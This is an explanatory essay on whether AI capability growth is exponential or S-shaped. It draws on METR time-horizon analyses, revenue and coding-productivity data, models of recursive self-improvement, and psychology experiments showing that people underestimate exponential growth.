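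The fitted curve is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a typical task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder than one that takes 3 minutes. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps look equally large on METR's chart.

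To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, the two statisticians divided the groups of related tasks into five parts, hid one part at a time and predicted its results from the other four. Both of their models beat the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curves, so the correction hardly affects the most recent horizons.

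Nguyen and Fithian say they don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's horizons. METR's fit doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend comes from the data. After rescaling, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each model's ability matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart therefore tracks ability well even where its minutes are slightly off, and the exponential growth in horizons becomes a straight line on the ability scale.

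Their result matters more for forecasts, because METR's longest task takes a person 30 hours and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between tasks that take a day and tasks that take a week, a small gain in ability could greatly lengthen horizons. If it rises steeply there, horizons could grow much more slowly even while ability keeps rising at the same rate. Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and AI success across a wide range of economically useful tasks.

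### Revenue and adoption

Doubling is meaningful for revenue, as it is for task length. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from \$6 billion in 2024 to more than \$20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over \$20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026). It doubled about every seven months. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near \$70 billion, which would mean doubling every five months since the end of 2025. The faster rate is uncertain, because another report had given just over \$40 billion seven weeks earlier.

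Annualized growth rates can exaggerate short bursts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company's revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to the French site Clubic. That means they roughly tripled in three months, and they would have to triple in each of the next three quarters to grow about 80-fold in a year (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81).

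Revenue also combines price with the amount sold. If a company's revenue triples in a year while its average price per token halves, it has sold six times as many tokens. It can earn more from an unchanged model by finding new customers, or less from a better one if competition drives prices down. Revenue is therefore a much better measure of customers' spending on AI than of a model's capability.

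Use of AI across the economy is growing far more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, the share doubles about every 28 months, or 0.9 doublings in two years. It can double only about twice more before every firm uses AI. The share also does not measure heavier use, because a firm that moves from one chatbot subscription to hundreds of AI agents still counts as one firm.

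### More code, few extra releases

Growing AI ability should show up first in software output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. It counted commits, the batches of changes a programmer saves. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with coding agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

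The gains shrank at each later stage. Projects increased by about 50% and releases by 30%, according to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works. Commits went through 1.5 doublings and releases only 0.4. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. App stores received somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, so faster coding leaves more work waiting at those steps. The team estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other, like left shoes without right ones. Higher values mean easier replacement.

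A standard production formula shows how strong a limit 0.25 is. If AI effort A and human effort H have equal weight, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The table keeps human effort at 1 and compares this with an elasticity of 1.

| AI effort | Output at an elasticity of 0.25 | Output at an elasticity of 1 |
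|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 3.16 |
| Unlimited | 1.26 | Unlimited |

Doubling AI effort raises output by 21%, and any further increase adds at most about 5 percentage points more. The equal weights are an illustration, but output would have a ceiling with any weights as long as human effort stays fixed and the elasticity is below 1.

Demand can also set a limit. Twice as many apps still compete for the same users' time, which is consistent with the flat total usage. Counting releases may also understate the benefit, for instance if developers put more features or better testing into each release.

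Use can also jump after a small gain in ability. A model whose success rate on a job rises from 90% to 99% may be able to work without constant checking, while one that doubles its rate from 1% to 2% is still useless to an employer. The ceiling in the table holds only while people do the remaining steps. If AI becomes good enough to review and release software too, output could rise quickly even if ability keeps improving at the same pace.

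## The dispute over whether the curve is exponential or S-shaped

An S-curve looks like an exponential until it gets close to its inflection point, so years of steady doubling in METR's time horizon fit either shape. In February 2026 three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve had already begun to bend. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted the curve

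$$h(d) = \gamma \cdot \sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. In their fit, growth was steepest on 6 June 2025 and had been slowing since. METR had tried an S-curve too, but its fit put the inflection point far in the future.

The team also proposed a model with two parts:

$$h(d) = \gamma_1 \cdot b(d) \cdot \left(1 + \gamma_2 \cdot r(d)\right)$$

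Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason before they answer. Each follows its own S-curve. The base curve's inflection point is 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the reasoning curve's is 6 June 2026. On this account, base models stopped improving quickly because scaling became too expensive, and reasoning then kept the overall trend going.

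### Hours or logarithms

The two teams probably get different inflection points because they measure error differently. Ge and colleagues fitted the simple S-curve by minimising the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits the horizon's logarithm. Suppose a curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon at 200 seconds, which is a hundred times too high but only 3.3 minutes off. If the curve is 10% off for GPT-5, whose horizon is about 140 minutes in that version of the data, it misses by 14 minutes. Squaring the errors in minutes gives the GPT-5 error 18 times the weight of the GPT-2 error, whereas squaring the errors in the logarithm gives the GPT-2 error more than 2,000 times the weight of the GPT-5 error.

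The simple S-curve mostly describes the models of 2024 and 2025, and it can be badly wrong about earlier models with almost no effect on its measured fit. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same ratio over equal periods, so a logarithmic scale is more natural for testing it.

The team's comparison of the curves has the same weakness. The table converts its mean squared errors into typical misses.

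| Curve | Typical miss |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 54 minutes |

The two-part exponential model in the last row should fit at least as well as METR's plain exponential, which it includes as a special case with γ<sub>2</sub> close to zero. It does three times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the success rates on individual tasks and then scored them on minutes. They concede that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, which favours curves with more parameters. They offer their result as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, which they also consider plausible.

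### The ceiling and the next models

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling of the simple S-curve, but a logistic curve's ceiling is always twice its height at the inflection point. The inflection date, June 2025, falls between the releases of o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes, and GPT-5. The curve's height at that point was therefore about two hours, which puts its ceiling at about four hours.

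The simple S-curve failed within months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours, three times the ceiling. Claude Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours. METR measured both on its newer set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage gives about six hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is still twice that, although the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is just below the adjusted ceiling. The whole interval for Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, is above the adjusted ceiling.

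Those results are much less informative about the two-part model. Its forecast stays close to METR's long-run trend until about 3 July 2026, so until then a result that fits one also fits the other. After that, the model probably allows little more than one further doubling, because the reasoning curve is already halfway up in June 2026 and the base curve is nearly flat.

METR's original chart ended in May 2026 with Mythos Preview, according to Nguyen and Fithian, two months before the forecasts diverge. Later evidence suggests growth has not plateaued. METR's November update reportedly found some abilities still growing exponentially. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 4.5 points between June and September. If roughly four points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, that rise alone would account for most of the growth the two-part model still allows. But each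 model's score is uncertain by several points, and nobody has checked the conversion at such long horizons.

### Stacked S-curves

Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about what happens when several technologies, each with its own S-curve, multiply together. They take k identical curves whose inflection points are a distance α apart:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Before the first inflection point, the product grows like e<sup>kx</sup>, a plain exponential. After the last one, it levels off. In between, it is roughly

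$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

The paper describes this middle phase as continued exponential growth, but with a shrinking base. The base shrinks because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and each curve adds one unit to the growth rate until its inflection point and almost nothing afterwards. With four curves, the product first grows 55-fold per unit of time, then about 20-fold, 7-fold and 2.7-fold, and then stops. On a log chart, this line bends downward throughout the middle phase, whereas METR's line has bent slightly upward since 2023.

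Stacked S-curves can produce a straight line on a log chart only if new curves join as old ones flatten. The two-part model allows this because the factor 1 + γ<sub>2</sub>r stays near 1 until reasoning starts to rise sharply. If a new technology arrives every year and each eventually multiplies the horizon by eight before levelling off, the total still grows exponentially, doubling three times a year on average for as long as such technologies keep arriving.

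According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, air speed records rose through a series of S-curves, as each of three or four generations of engine improved until it reached its limit and a better type replaced it. The last type reached about 3,500 km/h, and that record stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Forecasters who looked at only one engine type would have predicted the plateau too early, but they would have missed it if they had extrapolated from the whole series.

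Ge and colleagues therefore think the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, a question they leave to people who know the technology.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

In the same month, the statistician Jonas Moss reached a more modest conclusion from METR's newer data. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated task difficulty and model ability together, and tested four possible trajectories for ability over time. All four fitted the past data about equally well.

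| Path of ability over time | Meaning for the horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | Slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The dates depend on Moss's estimates of the horizons, so the gaps between the rows are more informative than the dates. The first three paths differ by ten months in when they reach a horizon of one month of work, and by two and a half years in when they reach 125 years. The S-curve may never reach either horizon.

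A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that the other shapes would fit the early models poorly. Moss added those models, and the scores still hardly differed, though no smooth curve fit a kink around mid-2024 well. The power law allowed for growth slower than exponential, but the data didn't support that. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but the data didn't narrow the range of dates Moss had assumed at the start.

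### How long an unexplained trend lasts

If the data don't show which curve is right, a forecaster needs a default. Scott Alexander proposed one on his blog Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, in the same post as the air speed example. He complains that people answer any alarming chart with "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", which is true but doesn't help predict when. His list of premature S-curves includes UN forecasters' repeated predictions that falling birth rates would level off and energy forecasters' repeated predictions that the growth of solar power would do the same. He puts Ge and colleagues first on the list.

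His default, which he calls Lindy's law, is that a trend nobody understands will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The reasoning assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let u be the fraction of that life that has passed, equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, so it is seven years old and its whole life is 7/u years. It ends within two years if

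$$\frac{7}{u} < 9, \quad \text{so} \quad u > \frac{7}{9}$$

and the chance of that is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander gets the same figure from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that the trend reaches an age of t years is 7/t. The chance that it reaches 14 is one half, so the median remaining life is seven years.

He also makes a different claim, that the trend should last another seven years "on average". The average in this distribution is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. Another Pareto distribution, with an average remaining life of seven years, gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years. The estimate depends just as much on the date chosen as the start of the trend.

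| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, median rule | Same, average rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (GPT-1) | 8 years | 20% | 36% |
| 2019 (GPT-2) | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2023 (GPT-4) | 3 years | 40% | 64% |
| 2024 (first reasoning models) | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

Someone who believes that the fast growth since 2024 is a new trend should therefore expect it to change much sooner than Alexander expects. That change could be a speedup or a slowdown, since the rule gives only the time until a trend changes shape.

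A deeper objection is that extending a trend without knowing its cause proves little. Lindy's law predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has, but we don't need it to predict a baby's weight because we know why growth stops. The law also assumes that we observe a trend at a random moment, whereas people notice trends when they are most spectacular, which may be near the end.

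Some causes of AI progress are also known, and they put limits on the rule. If the big cloud companies' capital spending kept growing at its 2026 rate for another seven years, it would exceed the US GDP of 2025. Without that growth, progress could continue only if something else replaced it.

Alexander accepts that the best way to forecast a process is to understand it. He offers the rule to people who reject all models of the process but still feel sure that the curve is about to flatten. It is a good reply to them, because anyone who predicts an early plateau also needs to give a cause for it. But the 22% figure has little support as a forecast.

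### Faster than exponential

Progress could also be faster than exponential. If AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI, each improvement could speed up the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

Growth that keeps speeding up may or may not become infinite in a finite time. If a quantity's doublings take 12 months, then 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, their total never exceeds 24 months, so on paper the quantity becomes infinite within two years. If the doublings instead take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months, with the n-th taking 12/n, growth still speeds up forever, but the total time has no limit and the quantity is finite on every date. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected this second kind of growth, and that the first kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It stresses the time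 an improvement takes to go once around the feedback loop. If a new model takes months to train and test, doublings that depend on new models can't keep getting shorter.

The companies say that the loop has started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI already speeds up the company's work, but that full self-improvement hasn't arrived and is "not inevitable". Its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, and engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share what they learn about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had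 grown 100-fold in six months.

None of these figures measures research progress. The developers on GitHub wrote more code but made few extra releases, and the 100-fold rise in computing for coding models measures only an input.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues work out a threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or computing if

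$$r \cdot s \cdot c > 1$$

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, s is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and c is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Growth from feedback alone fades if the product of the three is below 1 and is exponential if it is exactly 1.

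Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing, so r is about 1. Comparing models' scores with their training compute gives a c of about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if s is above 1/6.5, meaning that one more point has to make research at least 15% more productive.

There is almost no evidence about the value of s. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold for s to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% a point by the same arithmetic.

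*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the self-improvement loop to an epidemic with a reproduction number. When the number is above 1, each improvement sets off a larger one. At 9% a point, the number is about 0.56, so a gain of 1 leads to a further 0.56, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. In this simple picture, feedback could make an exponential more than twice as steep without making it accelerate forever. The paper also warns that fast progress doesn't prove the number is above 1, and that the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration.

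The gain per point may also have risen recently above its 9% average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the average over those eight would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Such an acceleration could itself follow an S-curve. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The paper calls this a growth spurt and predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check. Other bottlenecks are data, human judgement about what to try, and computing for experiments, which used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024.

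The slow growth that Naam found in OpenAI's real research tasks between June and October 2026 also speaks against a strong loop so far.

### Data that would separate the shapes

More measurements like the current ones won't settle the dispute quickly. At the inflection point, an exponential is twice as high as the matching S-curve. That gap is no larger than METR's error bars, which METR (2026) put in January at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. The gap grows to a factor of four after another 1.6 doubling times, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months. Even then, the gap will be detectable only if METR can still measure horizons accurately.

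Accurate measurement requires tasks much longer than 30 hours, with timed human attempts. Difficulty may not rise evenly with human time at those lengths, so Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading the horizons alongside a plot of the tasks' estimated difficulty against human time. The plot would help show whether a bend in the horizon curve comes from the tasks or the models.

Only the companies have the information needed to tell self-sustaining acceleration from rapid growth with other causes. If progress sped up while staff and computing grew more slowly, feedback would be the likely explanation. If all three sped up together, the chart of progress would look the same, but the cause would be unclear. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI models, and the share of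 technical advances that AI produced. An experiment that gave randomly chosen teams a better model would measure s directly. An easier way to find out how much limited computing holds research back is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

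## Experiments on how people estimate exponential growth

People extend exponential curves badly even when nobody disputes the growth rate. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on this. They gave psychology students at Penn State University the values of a pollution index for 1970 to 1974 (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict the 1979 value intuitively. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000.

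The students' answers were far too low. They behaved as if they correctly multiplied by the same factor every year but used a factor that was much too small. Wagenaar and Timmers express this as a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If the true yearly factor is e<sup>b</sup>, people use αe<sup>βb</sup>, where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. For the pollution index, b is 1, so even a β of 0.2 gives a yearly factor of 1.22 instead of 2.72. The prediction for 1979 is then about 400, less than 2% of the correct value.

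In a 1978 experiment by Wagenaar and Timmers, students underestimated exponential growth more when they saw more numbers from the same kind of curve. The 128 students in Leiden saw three, five or seven numbers, for instance 3, 20, 148 or 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. The correct continuation was about 8,100, but the fitted answers were about 780 for three numbers, 440 for five and 320 for seven. In all three groups β was close to zero, so the students hardly responded to the growth rate. Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that people who see a few widely spaced numbers get only a general feeling that the answer will be large.

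Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that people estimate exponential change better when the series falls than when it rises. The same growth can often be written either way, as tokens per dollar, which rises, or as dollars per token, which falls.

### Three formulas for a biased guess

Economists call this error exponential growth bias and have tried to describe it with a single number per person. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, compare three formulas for the value B that a person expects after time t, when a quantity starts at N<sub>0</sub> and grows at a rate r. Wagenaar and Sagaria's is

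$$B(t) = \alpha N_0 (1+r)^{\beta t}$$

An unbiased person has α = β = 1. Stango and Zinman, who studied household finance, fix α at 1, so that only β is left. Levy and Tasoff instead mix the correct answer with a linear one:

$$B(t) = w N_0 (1+r)^t + (1-w) N_0 (1 + rt)$$

Here w is the weight on the correct answer, and a person with w = 0 thinks growth is linear. All three are "as-if" models, meaning they are meant to predict people's answers without describing how people arrive at them.

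Suppose 974 people have a disease and the number grows by 26% a day for 30 days. Linear growth would add about 253 cases a day and reach 8,571, but the true figure is 999,253. By Levy and Tasoff's formula, someone who gives the linear and true figures equal weight expects about 504,000 cases, and someone who gives the true figure a weight (w) of 1% expects about 18,500. In Stango and Zinman's formula, a β of one half gives only about 31,000, because it halves the number of doublings, not the final result.

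### 974 cases growing by 26% a day

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) gave this example to 459 students at Swiss universities on 25 and 26 March 2020, after Switzerland had closed its schools and most shops because of the coronavirus. They excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and the largest remaining groups studied law, medicine and architecture. They asked participants not to use a calculator and paid a fixed fee, so no one earned more by cheating or by trying harder.

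Each student saw one of four versions of the problem. Half saw the daily growth rate and half saw the equivalent doubling time (three days for 26% growth, eight days for 9%). Half of each group then estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and the other half estimated how long it would take to reach a million cases. The table gives the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit of slowing it.

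| Question | Given the growth rate | Given the doubling time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) | about 1 million |
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) | about 13,000 |
| Days until a million cases, fast growth | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) | 30 |
| Days until a million cases, slow growth | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) | 80 |
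| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) | about 985,000 |
| Days gained by slowing the growth | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) | 50 |

Getting from 974 cases to a million takes ten doublings. The median guess of 15,000 allows for only four doublings, and the guess of 256,000 for eight. Much of the bias therefore depends on how the question is put, since counting ten doublings is far easier than compounding 26% growth thirty times in one's head.

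Questions about time are easier partly because miscounting the doublings produces a smaller error. Someone who counts eight doublings instead of ten is wrong by a factor of four about the number of cases, but by only six days out of 30 about the date. This doesn't explain why the errors were no longer biased in one direction. Thirty days is also a natural guess for someone who doesn't know the answer, but the students did about as well when the answer was 80 days.

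Neither formula fits both slow and fast growth with a single parameter value. Fitting Stango and Zinman's formula to the median guesses of the students who saw growth rates gives a β of 0.63 for slow growth and 0.39 for fast growth. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the weight w on the correct answer falls from 15% for slow growth to 0.6% for fast growth. A group's medians need not follow a formula for individuals, but a β or w estimated at one growth rate is clearly a poor predictor of guesses at another.

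Of the students who estimated cases, 83% of the group given growth rates and 91% of the group given doubling times thought that most other participants had guessed too low. Most of the students who recognized this bias in others had guessed too low themselves.

### Changes in the growth rate

The students did worst when asked how many cases a country would avoid by slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day. It would avoid nearly all of them, with 13,000 cases instead of a million. The median answer among students who saw growth rates was 8,600.

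The same bias only partly explains these answers. The number of cases avoided is the difference between the fast and slow outcomes, and every student also estimated those two outcomes separately, so Schonger and Sele could compare each answer with the one the student's own estimates implied. Among students who saw the question about avoided cases first, the answers were on average about 37% of the implied number with growth rates and 14% with doubling times. Among students who had already estimated the two outcomes, the averages were 69% and 81%. Estimating both outcomes first evidently helps, even though nobody told the students that the questions were connected.

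### Linear and log charts

Many researchers have hoped that log scales would keep people from underestimating exponential growth, since they turn an exponential into a straight line, which people extend fairly well. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people continued epidemic curves at a time when such curves were common in the news. They underestimated most on linear scales and at a more advanced stage of the epidemic. Their predictions from log-scaled charts were close to the correct values.

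Other experiments found that log scales confuse people. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) suspected that the two groups of researchers had tested different skills. They tested 99 students in Vilnius, half in foreign languages and half in computer science, and excluded four who rushed through. Each student saw invented case numbers for three countries on either a linear or a log scale.

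| Task | Correct on the linear scale | Correct on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Read off one day's cases | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Predict which of two countries a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

In the first task, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which on a log scale is about 300. Many students chose 500, as they would have on a linear axis. The computer scientists made this mistake more often than the language students (62% against 31%), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The last task had only two possible answers, so the 60% on the linear scale is little better than guessing.

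The students also predicted the number of cases on a later day, and guessed too low from the linear chart and too high from the log chart. A log scale makes steady growth easier to see but its size harder to judge, so a reader who wants to do both needs both charts, or a log chart labeled with the important values.

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study which found that noise in the data also affects how badly people misjudge exponential growth, and measurements of AI progress are very noisy.

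### Whether teaching helps

Schonger and Sele cite two studies in which lessons about exponential growth reduced the bias somewhat and two in which they made almost no difference. In Vilnius, a short lesson on how to read the charts improved answers on both scales. The computer scientists had done no better than the language students before the lesson, but they learned more from it.

Advising people to work through the intermediate steps has had mixed results. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues count it among the methods that clearly reduce the bias, but in Wagenaar's early experiments people who extended a series year by year did no better than those who extended it in one step. This is probably because they had to work out the growth factor themselves. Someone who thinks a quantity grows by a factor of 1.2 a year when it grows by 2.7 will repeat that mistake at every step, even if they calculate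 carefully. Working in steps should help more when people know the rate but have difficulty applying it.

People are poor judges of which kind of help they need. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered participants help with the arithmetic for a price. The amount participants were willing to pay was almost unrelated to how much the help would improve their answers.

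Schonger and Sele compare the bias to an optical illusion, which persists even when the viewer knows about it. They suggest converting growth rates into doubling times by dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. For growth of 26% a day, this gives a doubling time of 2.8 days, but the shortcut fails at the growth rates common in AI. They also want teachers to correct the belief that exponential growth is always fast, because people who believe it may overlook exponential growth in its early, slow stage.

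### Meikle's studies of beliefs about AI

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah, applied this research to AI. One of its six studies measured the bias at much higher growth rates than usual. Meikle asked 455 Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to imagine \$1 in a bank at one of six interest rates. They saw the balance for the first years and guessed, without calculating, what it would be after 20 and 40 years.

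| Interest per year | Correct after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$6.73 | 61% | \$45 | 79% |
| 25% | \$87 | 79% | \$7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | \$3,325 | 98% | \$11 million | 100% |
| 100% | \$1.05 million | 92% | \$1.1 trillion | 95% |
| 250% | \$76 billion | 99% | \$5.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 99% |
| 500% | \$3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 99% | \$1.3 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 95% |

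The median guess for what \$1 would grow to in 40 years at 50% interest was about \$135, when the correct answer was \$11 million. Forty years is far longer than anyone can plan for in AI, but the number of doublings is comparable. A time horizon that doubles every four months doubles 15 times in five years, while money at 50% interest doubles about 12 times in 20 years and 23 times in 40.

Another study tested what people knew about existing AI. In September 2017, 213 participants gave the year in which they thought computers would become able to do various tasks, or already had.

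| Task | Median answer | Year achieved, according to Meikle | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2020 | 2015 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2030 | 2016 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | 2020 | 2017 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2020 | 2017 | 5% |

Meikle attributes these answers to exponential growth bias, but they are weak evidence for it. Someone who hadn't heard about the January 2017 poker match would give a late date without misjudging exponential growth. Four tasks are also very few, and whether AI had mastered some of them is debatable. For cancer, the dissertation relies on a television report about IBM's Watson, which proposed treatments for patients who had already been diagnosed.

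The clearest test of the hypothesis that the public expects AI later than experts do produced evidence against it. Meikle asked 388 lay people questions from two older surveys of AI researchers, one about when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the other about when a computer would pass for a human in an hour-long written conversation (a Turing test).

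| Milestone and probability | Lay people, 2017 | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Most human jobs, 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
| Most human jobs, 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| Turing test, 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| Turing test, 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

Lay people expected both milestones earlier than the experts did. The comparison is loose, because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013, before much of the progress that the lay people could have read about, and only 21 experts answered the question about the Turing test. The experts could also be wrong. But the result fits Schonger and Sele's findings quite well, because all these questions were about dates, and in their Swiss experiment questions about time produced much less bias than questions about size.

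### Unwelcome implications

Meikle also looked for motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true. In one study, 802 participants chose how much more or less intelligent computers were than humans and how fast computers were improving each year. The program then calculated what their two answers implied after 50 years. Someone who thought humans were a thousand times more intelligent than computers and chose growth of 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Other participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

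Agreement with the result, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.29 for humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People therefore resisted the consequences of their own assumptions somewhat more when humans were the ones overtaken. But the effect is small, and even the human group slightly agreed on average. The disagreement is also hard to interpret, because being 600,000 times more intelligent has no clear meaning, and a participant could sensibly react to such a number by doubting the growth rate they had picked.

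In a further study, 639 people rated how much they agreed with predictions written in neutral, pleasant or unpleasant versions. One prediction was that by 2060 computers would be able to do most of the tasks humans do today. The pleasant version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the unpleasant version added that it would create mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would doubt that capable machines must lead to mass unemployment.

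The last study, with 909 participants, varied both the growth rate and the pleasantness of the outcome. People again agreed less with the unpleasant outcome, but Meikle found no sign that this made them worse at dealing with fast growth. The two biases, if both are at work, seem to add up without reinforcing each other.

Meikle and Bonner (2024) later published two experiments as *Unaware and Unaccepting*. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* reports that they tested several hundred American participants and again found that people resist unwelcome implications of growth rates they have chosen themselves. In it, Meikle illustrates the bias by saying that doubling a penny 64 times yields "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

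### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

In nearly all of these experiments, the growth rate is constant and either stated or easy to find, and the duration is fixed, so a low guess is a mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers, for example, told their students to assume that the process would go on "uninhibited".

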